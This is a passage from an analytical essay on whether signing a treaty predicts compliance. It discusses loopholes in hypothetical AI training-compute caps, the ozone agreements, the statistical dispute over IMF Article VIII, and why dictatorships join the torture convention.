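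A cap's depth also varies by state. A country whose largest planned run is X/1,000 gives up nothing under either cap, so a hundred signatures from such countries would be little evidence of how the few states with large data centres will behave.

Depth can also change after signing. If the state's largest run triples every year, it will reach 9X after two years and 27X after three, so even the loose cap will start to bind. Better algorithms reduce depth, because a state that can build the same model with a tenth of the computation loses little under a cap of X/10. Outsiders also may not know X. A government that plans a run of X but says before the talks that it plans 20X can present the loose cap as a sacrifice of half its programme.

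### Wording that removes depth

Negotiators can keep the figure X/10 in the text and still leave the state free to do what it planned, for example by using a vague verb. In *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), states "undertake to promote or establish, as appropriate" programmes to observe the ozone layer. If states only undertook to promote a cap as appropriate, it would be hard to identify a training run that broke the rule.

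Exemptions can also leave an agreement requiring little of a state. Under a defence exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, a state could keep its largest training run outside the agreement by moving it to a military laboratory. If each state sets its own target, a state can declare a cap ten times its planned level and then report perfect compliance.

A state can also weaken an agreement by interpreting its terms narrowly. The US-Soviet missile defence treaty banned the testing of space-based "components". According to Chayes and Chayes, the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based system, so a unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against internal rules. It approved devices that lacked, for example, the power to work as components. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. A state under a training cap could similarly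 divide one large run into many small ones and count each separately.

Chayes and Chayes defend general language in some treaties because detailed rules create their own loopholes. The North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, is worded very broadly and has lasted well. But allies mostly want the same thing, while rivals who each hope to build the more powerful AI system have more reason to exploit vague wording.

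In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025), who oppose such treaties, complain that AI agreements so far offer aspirational principles and ambiguous plans. They also warn that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. Both complaints may be fair, but they apply to different agreements, since a state can hardly violate an aspiration and an agreement it had reason to violate would have some depth.

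### Can a shallow agreement deepen?

The best defense of shallow agreements is that they can be a first step. Chayes and Chayes describe a common strategy of starting with low obligations so that many states join, then raising them as the parties gain experience. Their main example is the effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, were destroying it.

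The Vienna Convention of 1985 required states to cooperate on research but not to cut their use of CFCs. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by the end of the century. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, and later amendments added more chemicals and controls.

The states that signed the shallow Vienna Convention later accepted the deeper agreements that followed. *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009), a table from the UN Environment Programme, lists the dates. Of the convention's 28 signatories (27 states and the European Community), all but Peru signed the Montreal Protocol, and Peru joined in 1993. All 28 accepted the London amendment, 20 of them by the end of 1992. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus accepted the next amendment, agreed in Copenhagen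 in 1992, only between 2002 and 2007.

But almost every other country accepted the deeper texts too. By October 2009, all 196 parties to the convention had also joined the protocol, and 193 had accepted the London amendment. Only the timing of acceptance can therefore distinguish the early signatories from the rest. By the end of 1988, 22 of the 28 early signatories had ratified the Montreal Protocol, compared with 8 of the other 168 eventual parties. Of the countries that ratified by then, 73% had signed the Vienna Convention, while under 4% of the rest had, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 20.

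That is far higher than the ratio of 3.4 for the International Monetary Fund, but it only reflects which states would ratify quickly, which is easier than cutting emissions. Some of the 168 were not yet independent states in 1988, which inflates the ratio a little. Many of the signatories were also rich countries with environmental ministries and active scientists, so an observer could have guessed that they would ratify first.

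Researchers also disagree about how much the Montreal Protocol required of its members beyond what they would have done anyway. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that the emissions cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, without real cooperation. Wagner (2009) objected that their emissions data were largely estimates and showed bigger cuts than countries had reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler replied that governments at the time were responding to those same estimates. That supports their account of what governments believed, but it is not evidence that the cuts took place. If the actual cuts were smaller, the protocol required more of its members than the 1997 result suggests. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions paths with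 and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol made a difference.

The ozone agreements deepened partly because evidence against CFCs grew stronger and the protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. China and India, which had not signed the shallow text in 1985, joined the protocol once the terms suited them, in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting had agreed on financial help for developing countries. Both accepted the deeper London amendment on the day they joined. Downs and colleagues themselves say that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

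Other shallow agreements have had worse results. Mediterranean states also began with a general convention, in 1976, and added protocols on dumping and other pollution. According to Downs and colleagues, the states reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and provided no way to enforce the rules that remained. Pollution had increased by 1995.

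## Screening and constraining

The Mediterranean states might have polluted just as much without their convention, or even more. To measure the effect of joining an agreement, a researcher has to estimate how its members would have behaved outside it. Political scientists have debated that estimate most thoroughly for the IMF's Article VIII, under which members promise not to restrict current-account payments.

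Between 1967 and 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of country-years and other members in 76%. Part of that 50-point gap may come from screening, because the states that chose to sign were already less inclined to restrict. The rest comes from constraining, meaning that signing changed what they did. Let *N* be the non-signatories' rate of restrictions, *S* the signatories' rate, and *S₀* the rate signatories would have had if they had not signed. Then

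*N* − *S* = (*N* − *S₀*) + (*S₀* − *S*)

where *N* − *S₀* is screening and *S₀* − *S* is constraining. Nobody can observe *S₀*. If it was 70%, the treaty accounts for 44 of the 50 points. If it was 30%, the treaty accounts for 4. Both sides of the dispute used the same data, so almost everything between them turns on how to estimate that one number.

### The original estimate

A government short of foreign currency has a reason to restrict payments. New IMF members could keep their existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no time limit, and many were slow to give it up. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a member had only a 50% chance of accepting Article VIII within 31 years of joining.

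The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting Article VIII and rarely punishes a breach. Simmons argued that markets enforce it instead. The article sets a clear standard, IMF staff regularly review each member's policy, and traders and investors who relied on the promise can take their business elsewhere if a government breaks it.

To test this, Simmons compared 133 members, controlling for conditions that push governments towards restrictions, such as volatile trade prices, slow growth, payments deficits and reliance on IMF credit. She also controlled for the number of years since a country's last restriction. Her model put the chance of restricting payments at 87% for a non-signatory and 69% for an otherwise identical signatory.

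The difference was largest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and then faded. After five years without restrictions, the chance of a relapse was 3.5% for signatories and 5.8% for other countries, and by the sixth year the treaty made almost no difference. Simmons argues that the commitment helps a government through the first fragile years. By the end of them, officials have dismantled the system of controls and businesses have adjusted to open payments.

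Some signatories had far worse records than these averages. The Dominican Republic had accepted Article VIII and restricted payments in all 31 years of the data, and El Salvador did so in 27 of them. Thirty-eight members never restricted payments after signing, although several had signed only recently.

Simmons conceded in a footnote that governments had not accepted Article VIII at random and that the estimate did not correct for this. One standard correction needs a variable that affects whether a state accepts the article but is otherwise unrelated to the state's restrictions, and no such variable was obvious.

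### Von Stein's three equations

Von Stein's objection begins with the timing of the big fall in restrictions. The share of eventual signatories that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed, as one would expect from the IMF's vetting. Von Stein found that economic conditions did not explain the fall. With those conditions held constant, states within four years of signing were about 18 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories. Even eventual signatories further from signing restricted payments less than states that never signed.

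Von Stein imagines a country whose leaders adopt the IMF's economic outlook, lift restrictions, and sign about four years later. Because no economic statistic records the leaders' change of outlook, a researcher using an ordinary regression would attribute its effects to the treaty.

Her remedy is a model with three equations. For a given state in a given year, they are:

1. Propensity to sign: *z** = *θ* + *wγ* + *μ*
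2. A signatory's propensity to restrict: *y*ₛ* = *α*ₛ + *x*ₛ*β*ₛ + *ε*ₛ
3. A non-signatory's propensity to restrict: *y*ₙ* = *α*ₙ + *x*ₙ*β*ₙ + *ε*ₙ

All three equations have the same structure. The first term is a baseline. The middle term covers what researchers can measure. In it, *w* and *x* are conditions such as economic growth, and *γ* and *β* are how much each condition matters. The last term, *μ* or *ε*, covers everything researchers cannot measure. If the total is above zero, the state signs (in the first equation) or restricts payments (in the other two). Restrictions have separate equations for signatories and non-signatories because a state is either one or the other in any year, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes.

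An ordinary regression assumes that *μ* and *ε* are unrelated, whereas von Stein's model estimates the correlation between them. A conversion like the one above makes leaders keener to sign, which raises *μ*, and less keen to restrict, which lowers *ε*. If such hidden causes are common, the correlation should be negative. Von Stein estimated it at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

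A correlation of −0.53 is substantial. In the model, a state whose measurable conditions alone would give it an even chance of restricting payments has only about a 26% chance if its hidden inclination to sign is one standard deviation above average. An ordinary regression would attribute this lower chance to the treaty.

Von Stein suggests that the result is weaker among non-signatories because the IMF can discourage unready states from signing but cannot oblige willing ones to sign. The signatories of Article VIII should therefore include few unwilling states, while the non-signatories should include a fair number of willing ones.

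To isolate the effect of signing, von Stein estimated the average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments, first with the equation for non-signatories and then with the equation for signatories. Signing lowered the chance by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions. From the second year the effect was close to zero, though the standard method put it at 23 points in the second year. Von Stein concluded that selection bias accounts for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method attributes to the treaty, depending on the year.

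### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins accept that selection bias is a real problem, but they found a flaw in von Stein's solution. She wanted the signing equation to reflect conditions up to the moment of signing, so she added a marker that equals 1 in every year after a state signs and 0 otherwise. Because only signatories can have a 1, the marker predicts membership perfectly, and giving it more weight always improves the model's fit slightly, however large the weight already is. No best estimate exists, and the software reports whatever number it has reached when it stops searching. Simmons and Hopkins counted 1,232 observations to which the model gave a probability of signing above 99.9999%. Statisticians would call von Stein's estimator inconsistent, which means that its results would not approach the truth even with unlimited data.

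The flaw probably undermines the correlation of −0.53 most. When the model gives a state a probability of 1 of having signed, hidden causes of signing have nothing left to explain, so under von Stein's formulas the observation carries no information about the correlation. That seems to apply to all but about 56 of the 1,288 signatory observations. The remainder should be the years in which states signed, and the IMF generally did not let a member accept Article VIII while it was restricting payments. The correlation may therefore reflect the IMF's admission procedure more than any lasting difference between governments. Von Stein's evidence on timing is unaffected because it does not depend on this model.

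Simmons and Hopkins also object that the model depends on the untestable assumption that the hidden factors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Von Stein could have relied on this assumption less by including a variable that affects restrictions only through signing. Several variables appear only in her signing equation, but she gives no reason to think they affect restrictions only through signing.

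Most usefully, they changed one modelling choice at a time. Von Stein had changed several at once and attributed the whole difference to selection. The table gives the estimated effect of signing for countries one year past their last restriction.

| Model | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's method | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with a probit curve instead of a logit curve | 22 | 17 to 27 |
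| Simmons's model with von Stein's treatment of time | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model with both correlations fixed at zero | 16 | 3 to 31 |
| Von Stein's full model | 13 | −4 to 29 |

Logit and probit are two common curves for turning measured conditions into a probability. The choice between them matters less than how a model treats time. Simmons let the risk of a relapse decline along a smooth curve as years passed, while von Stein used separate markers for the first two years and a straight line after that.

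Allowing for hidden causes lowers the estimate only from 16 to 13 percentage points, so von Stein overstated how much of the gap was due to selection. But the table also weakens Simmons's original result, since one defensible change in the handling of time halves the effect. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge this and say the real problem is that the results depend on the choice of model. They add that even the smaller estimates matter. A fall in the risk of relapse from 24% to 11%, about 13 points, means that more than half of the expected relapses do not happen.

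Part of the disagreement was about whose behaviour to measure. Von Stein estimated the effect of signing on the average non-signatory. For countries that had restricted payments within the past year, her model gives an effect of 10 points for non-signatories and 14 for signatories. A government trying to recruit new signatories needs the first estimate, but the second is the relevant one for judging the treaty's record.

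### Matching signatories with similar outsiders

Simmons and Hopkins then made their own estimate, using a method called matching. They paired each signatory with a non-signatory that was as similar as possible before the signing, then compared what the two did next.

Simmons and Hopkins divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these, a country signed in the fifth year, which left four years to compare beforehand and one year to observe afterwards. Another 1,634 periods without a signing supplied possible comparisons. For each period, they calculated a propensity score, the probability that the country would sign given everything measured about it. The score averaged 43% for the countries that signed and 2% for the rest. Most of the possible comparisons were therefore useless, because the typical non-signatory was very different from the typical signatory.

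They required each pair to have restricted payments equally often over the first four years and to have similar propensity scores. Von Stein was concerned about hidden commitment to open markets, so they looked for signs of it in other policies. A government that has freed capital movements, or joined GATT or the World Trade Organization (WTO), probably wants an open economy whatever it does about Article VIII. The matched groups were similar on these measures, as well as on income, growth and dozens of other variables.

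The researchers matched between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories with partners, depending on which of five methods they used to fill in missing data. Signatories were 17.7 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments in the year of signing (interval −0.7 to 35.6) and 24.2 points less likely the following year (interval 3.9 to 43.1).

The second result is close to Simmons's original estimate, and matching makes it less sensitive to the choice of model. But the interval is so wide that the treaty could barely matter or could transform policy. The result also covers only one year after signing, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

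The matched signatories were also unusual in that their rate of restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing, whereas von Stein found a steep decline among signatories as a whole. Most early reformers probably dropped out of the comparison because few non-signatories had a similar record. The estimate of 24.2 points therefore applies mainly to governments that were still restricting payments shortly before they signed.

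Matching countries on four years of records can miss a hidden cause. Suppose two governments have identical records for four years, and then one decides to liberalise in the fifth. It lifts its restrictions, as the IMF expects of a new signatory, and accepts Article VIII a few months later. Its partner does neither. The method would attribute the whole difference to signing, though the decision to liberalise caused both the signing and the lifting of restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching assumes there are no such unmeasured causes. They recommend that specialists review each pair and ask what else set the two countries apart, which is slow but would catch cases like this one.

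### Why a treaty can do both

Von Stein's article treats screening largely as an alternative to constraining. Simmons and Hopkins reply that the two happen at different times. Screening happens at the start, when a government signs because it expects to comply. Some years later, an unforeseen currency crisis makes restrictions tempting. The agreement then constrains the government because it staked its reputation by signing, so it tries harder to avoid restrictions than a government that made no promise. Simmons had made a similar point in 2000, arguing that Article VIII is permanent and that over thirty to fifty years any government will sometimes find it inconvenient to keep payments open.

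On this account, an observer should look for signs of constraint when compliance becomes difficult, since a willing state would comply in calm years anyway. The financial crisis of the late 1990s was one such time, and the results were mixed. Several signatories, including Singapore and South Korea, imposed restrictions after years of compliance.

Even with Simmons's peak estimate of 27 points for the effect of signing, screening accounts for nearly half of the original 50-point gap. If signing had lowered the rate of restrictions by that much in every year, which nobody claims, signatories would have restricted payments in 53% of years without the treaty, leaving 23 points for screening. Simmons's overall estimate of 18 points would leave 32, and von Stein's first-year effect of 13 points would leave 37. On either of those two figures, the kind of government that signed explains more of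 the gap than the effect of signing does.

### Reforms that come before the signature

Von Stein and Simmons and Hopkins disagree about why restrictions fell before governments signed. Von Stein argues that governments reformed for their own reasons and signed once they had finished. Simmons and Hopkins argue that governments reformed because they planned to sign and wanted to be sure they could comply. If Simmons and Hopkins are right, the treaty caused reform before governments signed it, and a study that measures only changes after signing understates its effect.

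Von Stein anticipated this reply and gave four reasons to doubt it.

- The IMF urged members to lift restrictions first and usually raised the legal commitment only afterwards. If the commitment had been a strong incentive, the IMF would have stressed it from the start.
- Restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became more common later. A government that had reformed to build a reputation would hardly throw it away so soon.
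- Future signatories behaved better than other states long before they could have been preparing to sign.
- The selection model found little constraining effect once a state had signed.

The last reason is the weakest because the model is flawed. The relapse after signing is better evidence, though the IMF's admission procedure made compliance unusually high in the signing year, so some return to normal was likely anyway. Long-standing differences between the groups show that screening took place, but some governments may also have reformed to qualify.

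Better evidence would come from cases where the chance to sign changed for reasons unrelated to a country's own policy. If the IMF had closed Article VIII to new signatories for five years, for example, researchers could have tested whether the prospect of signing was driving reforms by checking whether governments postponed them. Cabinet papers could also show whether ministers mentioned Article VIII when they decided to lift restrictions.

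The two sides' practical conclusions are closer than the tone of their dispute suggests. Von Stein ends by asking when the prospect of membership is enough to make a state comply. This leaves open the possibility that entry requirements change behaviour. If they do, negotiators who want reform would do well to demand it before admission, as the IMF did.

### Estimating what governments want

Simmons and Hopkins inferred a government's preferences from its trade and capital policies, whereas Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, inferred them from the treaties each state had joined. The method comes from research on legislatures, in which political scientists use votes to place legislators on a scale, so that two members who usually vote alike are close together. Lupu treated joining a treaty much like voting for it and estimated each state's position on a similar scale.

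Lupu's method matches countries on their past treaty choices as well as their other characteristics. Two countries might have the same income, type of government and record on torture, but one tends to join the treaties that liberal democracies join and the other tends to stay out of them. Ordinary matching could pair these countries, but Lupu's method would not, because their past choices suggest that they want different things.

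With states matched in this way, Lupu found that joining the UN convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but found no such effect for the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights. These results differ even though the method was the same, which is a reason to distrust any general claim that human rights treaties work or fail.

The method assumes that joining treaties reflects what a government wants. The obstacles to ratification that Simmons described in 2009 weaken that assumption. The United States looks less willing than it is, while a government that ratifies everything for praise looks enthusiastic. Matching may then pair an insincere member with a sincere outsider, and a treaty that improved some members' conduct could appear to have had no effect. A government's general position on treaties may also miss a change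 on one subject, such as when a new government cares about police torture and little else. An estimate too small to distinguish from zero may still reflect a modest real effect, especially for torture, which governments hide.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers can calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn a result, though no method can measure the cause itself. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed the usual test for this in matched pairs.

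Suppose, for example, that researchers match signatories with non-signatories and find 20 pairs in which only one state complied. The signatory complied in 15 of them. If signing had no effect and the states in each pair had been equally likely to sign, signatories would be the ones that complied in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

Suppose a hidden cause, such as a minister's private convictions, strongly favours compliance and could make one state's odds of signing twice those of the other state in its pair. In a pair where only one state complied, the chance that it was the signatory could then be as high as two in three, even if the treaty did nothing. A result of 15 or more out of 20 such pairs would occur up to 30% of the time. Even a much weaker hidden cause, which raised the odds of signing by a quarter, could raise the chance of that result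 to 6%, just above the conventional cutoff of 5%, so the result would be fragile. Had the signatory complied in all 20 pairs, even the stronger cause could hardly explain it.

The test shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result, but not whether such a cause exists. Readers have to judge that from what they know about the cases. For Article VIII, the suspected cause is a government's decision to liberalise, which could easily double the odds of signing. Simmons and Hopkins did not report a test of this kind, but their result would probably not withstand a cause that strong, because they had fewer than 50 pairs and their interval reaches down to 3.9 points. Research on the main nuclear weapons treaty has the same problem, since a government that has privately given up on the bomb is more likely both to join and to comply.

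### Treaty effects across fields

Article VIII is a single promise about money, and Lupu's results concern three human rights treaties. A team led by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman tried to find out how treaties perform in general. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties. The team published its review in 2022 and based its combined estimates on the 82 stronger studies.

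Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to poorer human rights practices and more child labour.

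The evidence is weaker than that title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough. The result for the children's convention is especially hard to interpret because nearly every country has ratified it. With almost no non-members left for comparison, researchers have to rely on the order in which states joined or on changes over time, and many other things changed over the same years.

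The review also had to combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so it converted each result into a Z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This puts all the studies on one scale, but the Z-statistic also depends on how much data a study had. With four times as many observations, the same effect typically produces a Z-statistic twice as large. Trade economists have records for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while a study of human rights may have one rough score per country per year. Some of the advantage of trade treaties could therefore come from better data.

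The evidence on trade is also less settled than the review implies. The first statistical study of whether the WTO increases trade found no significant effect, and later studies have reached conflicting conclusions. Journals often prefer striking results, which can leave failed treaties out of the published record. Research on the WTO shows no sign of this bias, perhaps because the debate began with a null result, but fields without such a debate may be more prone to it.

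The main limitation of a review is that it cannot correct bias in the studies it combines. If most of them attribute to treaties differences that existed before any state joined, the combined estimate will contain the same error and look more precise. Because selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is, the poor results for human rights and security are more convincing, while the good results for trade and finance should be read with caution. Article VIII is among the successful agreements, and after two decades of reanalysis it is still unclear how much of its success is due to screening.

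Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms in treaties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's published plan, already included this comparison, so the team did not choose it after seeing the data. Penalties may make members behave better, or they may keep out states that expect to cheat. Either effect would make a signature on an enforceable agreement more informative about later compliance.

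Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those that started at ratification. Hoffman reports that the effects were much smaller by ratification and absent by entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do, through contact with others and pressure to conform. This is possible, and it would mean that agreements that are never ratified could still influence governments. But the IMF's history suggests another explanation. If governments tend to reform first and sign soon afterwards, measuring from signing will attribute the results of those earlier reforms to the treaty.

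The studies may also be comparing different groups of states. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* points out that states often join a treaty by accession, which is ratification without an earlier signature, so a list of signatories omits some committed members. The list can also include states that have since reduced their commitment, such as Russia, which withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests in 2023 but left its signature in place.

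Some signatures mainly reflect who took part in the negotiations. Across 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, states that had joined the negotiations were more likely to sign but not necessarily more likely to ratify. Diplomats who have spent years on a text have their own reasons to want it signed, whether or not their government later acts on it. A signature from a state that helped write an agreement should therefore change a forecast of compliance less than one from a state that stayed out of the negotiations.

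## Signing without intending to comply

In the cases so far, treaties looked more effective than they were because the states that joined were often already inclined to comply. Selection can have the opposite effect with human rights treaties, because some governments that join have terrible records and no plan to improve them.

Simmons (2009) divides governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value what the treaty requires and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers, which she calls "false positives", join for short-term credit or relief from criticism and do not expect to change much. Sincere non-ratifiers, which she calls "false negatives", stay out because of legislatures, federalism or courts. Simmons finds that strategic ratifiers tend to be fairly authoritarian, and she attributes their choice to short-sightedness or mistakes about the consequences of joining.

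The first two groups look the same on the day they ratify, so only their records can tell them apart. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often had records no better than other countries', and sometimes worse. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention against Torture later had higher levels of torture than countries that stayed out. Hathaway warned that her analysis could not separate the effect of a treaty from whatever had led countries to ratify it.

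Vreeland (2008) looked at which states join the torture convention. Among democracies, those that did not torture joined fastest. Dictatorships showed the opposite pattern between 1985 and 1996. Frequent torturers ratified at a rate of 5.8% a year and occasional torturers at 3.4%, while none of the non-torturing dictatorships ratified. Political scientists have offered two main explanations, both concerning the ruler's opponents at home.

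### A concession to opposition parties

In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland argues that legal opposition parties lead dictators to join the UN Convention Against Torture and also make torture more common. He argues that torture itself does not lead dictators to join.

A dictatorship that bans all other parties rules by fear, so few people dare to oppose it and it has fewer opponents to torture. Once the ruler legalises other parties, some dissent becomes acceptable, but nobody knows exactly how much, so some people go too far and the police torture them. The new parties also press the ruler for concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one to grant. A dictatorship without other parties faces no such pressure, and it would rather not weaken the fear it depends on by joining.

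The concession carries little risk because governments can decline the parts that expose them to complaints. Two optional articles let the convention's committee consider allegations from other states and individuals. Of 122 dictatorships, 46 signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both articles.

In Vreeland's data, dictatorships that allowed other parties tended to torture more and were more likely to sign the convention. Under Paul Biya in Cameroon, torture averaged 2.2 on Hathaway's five-point scale while other parties were illegal and 4.4 after he legalised them in 1992. Across dictatorships, one with little torture in a given year had a 7% chance of practising a lot of it the next year if it banned other parties, and a 14% chance if it allowed them. Dictatorships that allowed other parties also signed the convention at 2.1 to 2.9 times the rate of those that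 banned them, depending on what else the model included.

With the full set of controls, Vreeland found no clear link between torture and signing. The estimated ratio for torture's effect on the rate of signing fell from 1.8 to 1.2, and the lower estimate could easily be due to chance. But missing data had also reduced the signings in the analysis from 43 to 30, so the smaller sample may partly explain the weaker result.

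Conrad similarly argues in *Divergent Incentives for Dictators* (2014) that an opposition party can give a dictator reasons both to join the convention and to violate it.

Vreeland argues that opposition parties want a treaty that does not restrain the ruler because they see it as a small step in the right direction. Chile's experience suggests that such a step can matter. Augusto Pinochet legalised parties in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next. A decade later, after he had left power, British judges relied on the convention in ruling that Britain could extradite him to Spain.

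### A show of resolve

The Pinochet case is also central to the second explanation. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue that some dictators sign because they do not intend to comply and want their opponents to know it.

The argument depends on when a dictator risks punishment. While in office, he has little to fear from the convention, since his own courts will not indict him and foreign governments rarely arrest sitting leaders. He has more to fear once deposed, because any member country he flees to must either extradite him or put him on trial. Signing and then torturing is therefore a gamble on staying in power. A ruler who expects to crush his opponents can take that gamble, but it would be unwise for one who may soon have to flee.

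Hollyer and Rosendorff turn this into a model with two players, a government and its opposition. Holding office is worth *C* to the opposition and *C* + *R* to the government, where *C* is greater than 1 and *R* lies between 0 and 1. Only the government knows *R*, its extra determination to keep power. The game has four steps:

1. Chance determines *R*.
2. The government decides whether to sign.
3. The opposition chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into removing the government, while the government chooses how much repression, *t*, to use. Each unit costs 1.
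4. The government survives with probability *π* = *t*/(*t* + *e*). If it signed and falls, its leaders pay a penalty *P*.

The payoffs are then:

- opposition: (1 − *π*)*C* − *e*
- government that has not signed: *π*(*C* + *R*) − *t*
- government that has signed: *π*(*C* + *R*) − *t* − (1 − *π*)*P*

The last line can be rearranged as *π*(*C* + *R* + *P*) − *t* − *P*. A signatory therefore fights as hard as if office were worth *P* more than before, because losing it is now worse.

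A very determined government represses heavily and seldom falls, so it rarely incurs the penalty. It also gains more than a weaker government if the opposition eases off. When *P* is neither too low nor too high, governments above some level of determination sign and the rest don't. The opposition reduces its effort when a government signs, because it infers that the government is determined, and tries harder when a government doesn't sign, because it infers weakness.

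Only a narrow range of penalties sorts governments in this way. Solving the model with *C* just above 1 gives a range of about 2% to 13% of what office is worth to the opposition. With *C* at 2, the upper limit is below 3%. Above the limit nobody signs, because signing does not discourage the opposition enough to justify the risk. At the 13% limit, it reduces the opposition's effort by only about 9%. A different formula for survival would change these figures. Since *P* reflects the chance of prosecution as well as the punishment, a small risk of prison could fall within the range. But the theory works only if dictators think a trial is possible and fairly unlikely.

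### Testing the model

The model predicts that the regimes that torture most will sign, and that signatories will stay in office longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff give three reasons for the longer survival. Determined regimes would have lasted longer anyway (a selection effect), their opponents become discouraged (an information effect), and their leaders fight harder to stay in office and avoid prosecution (a commitment effect). The model does not firmly predict whether torture rises or falls after signing, because a weaker opposition reduces the need for it but the fear of prosecution increases the incentive to use it.

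Hollyer and Rosendorff tested these predictions on autocracies between 1985 and 1996.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did future signatories torture more before signing? | They were about 15 points more likely to get the worst score on a three-point scale, and about 5 points more likely to get one of the two worst scores on Hathaway's scale |
| Did signatories stay in power longer? | Their risk of removal was about half that of other regimes, or just over a third after excluding leaders who inherited a signature |
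| Did civil war deaths fall after signing? | Yes, by about 480 to 630 a year on the lower of two sets of estimates |
| Did strikes, riots and other unrest fall? | 23 of 28 estimates pointed to a fall, but only two, both for strikes, were statistically significant |
| Did torture fall? | Slightly on Hathaway's scale, with no clear change on the other |

The basic test of the survival result has a problem, because a leader who rules for twenty years has many more chances to sign than one who falls after six months. Signatories would therefore tend to have longer tenures even if signing had nothing to do with survival. Hollyer and Rosendorff repeated the test without the shortest-lived regimes, which helps a little. A better version compares regimes year by year and counts a regime as a signatory only after it has signed. In that version, signatories' risk of removal was about a quarter to a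 third of the risk for other regimes, although one of the four estimates was not statistically significant and the analysis included only about 40 removals.

The evidence that opponents gave up is weaker. The fall in civil war deaths depends on the few countries that were at war when they signed. The 28 estimates of unrest cover seven kinds of event in four versions each, so they amount to far fewer than 28 separate tests. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that the survival results do not show that signing keeps dictators in power.

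A 2010 post on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, admired the theory's ingenuity but asked whether tough dictators have better ways to prove their toughness than signing treaties. In a draft of their article, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) replied that torture alone would be a poor signal, because weak regimes would torture too in order to look strong. They accept that dictators have other signals and claim only that signing the convention is one of them. This defence is reasonable, but the signal still works only if opposition leaders notice the signature and understand the legal risk the dictator has taken.

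Chad shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations. Idriss Déby signed the convention in June 1995 while fighting an armed opposition that he repressed with widespread torture. The next year he won an election marred by reports of irregularities, and several rebel groups made peace in 1997. Hollyer and Rosendorff present the signature as a successful show of resolve. But Déby had legalised opposition parties in 1992, so Vreeland counts Chad as evidence for his own theory. Records of how opposition leaders reacted could help settle the matter, because they should have welcomed the signature if it was a concession and been alarmed if it was a threat.

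### When a signature predicts violation

If either explanation is right, a dictatorship's signature can be evidence that it will violate the agreement, which means the likelihood ratio is below 1. Vreeland's figures suggest a ratio of roughly 0.59, since dictatorships that tortured occasionally ratified at 3.4% a year and those that tortured frequently at 5.8%. If an observer thinks a dictatorship is equally likely to be either type, and it ratifies this year, the observer should lower the chance that it tortures only occasionally from 50% to 37%.

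If Vreeland is right, an observer who already knows that a dictatorship allows opposition parties learns little more about torture from its signature. Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory implies that the signature reveals a determination to hold power that outsiders could not otherwise observe.

Later results suggest some caution about applying the ratio elsewhere. In *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) looked at how autocrats behaved before they ratified four human rights agreements. On the three-point torture scale, future ratifiers of the Genocide Convention, the civil and political rights covenant and the torture convention had worse records than other autocrats, although the covenant result was borderline. On a broader scale of political repression, only future ratifiers of the Genocide Convention clearly differed from other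 autocrats. They also cite two studies that found no difference between the records of states that joined and states that did not. A dictatorship's signature is therefore poor evidence of restraint, but whether it is evidence of abuse seems to depend on the treaty and on how abuse is measured.

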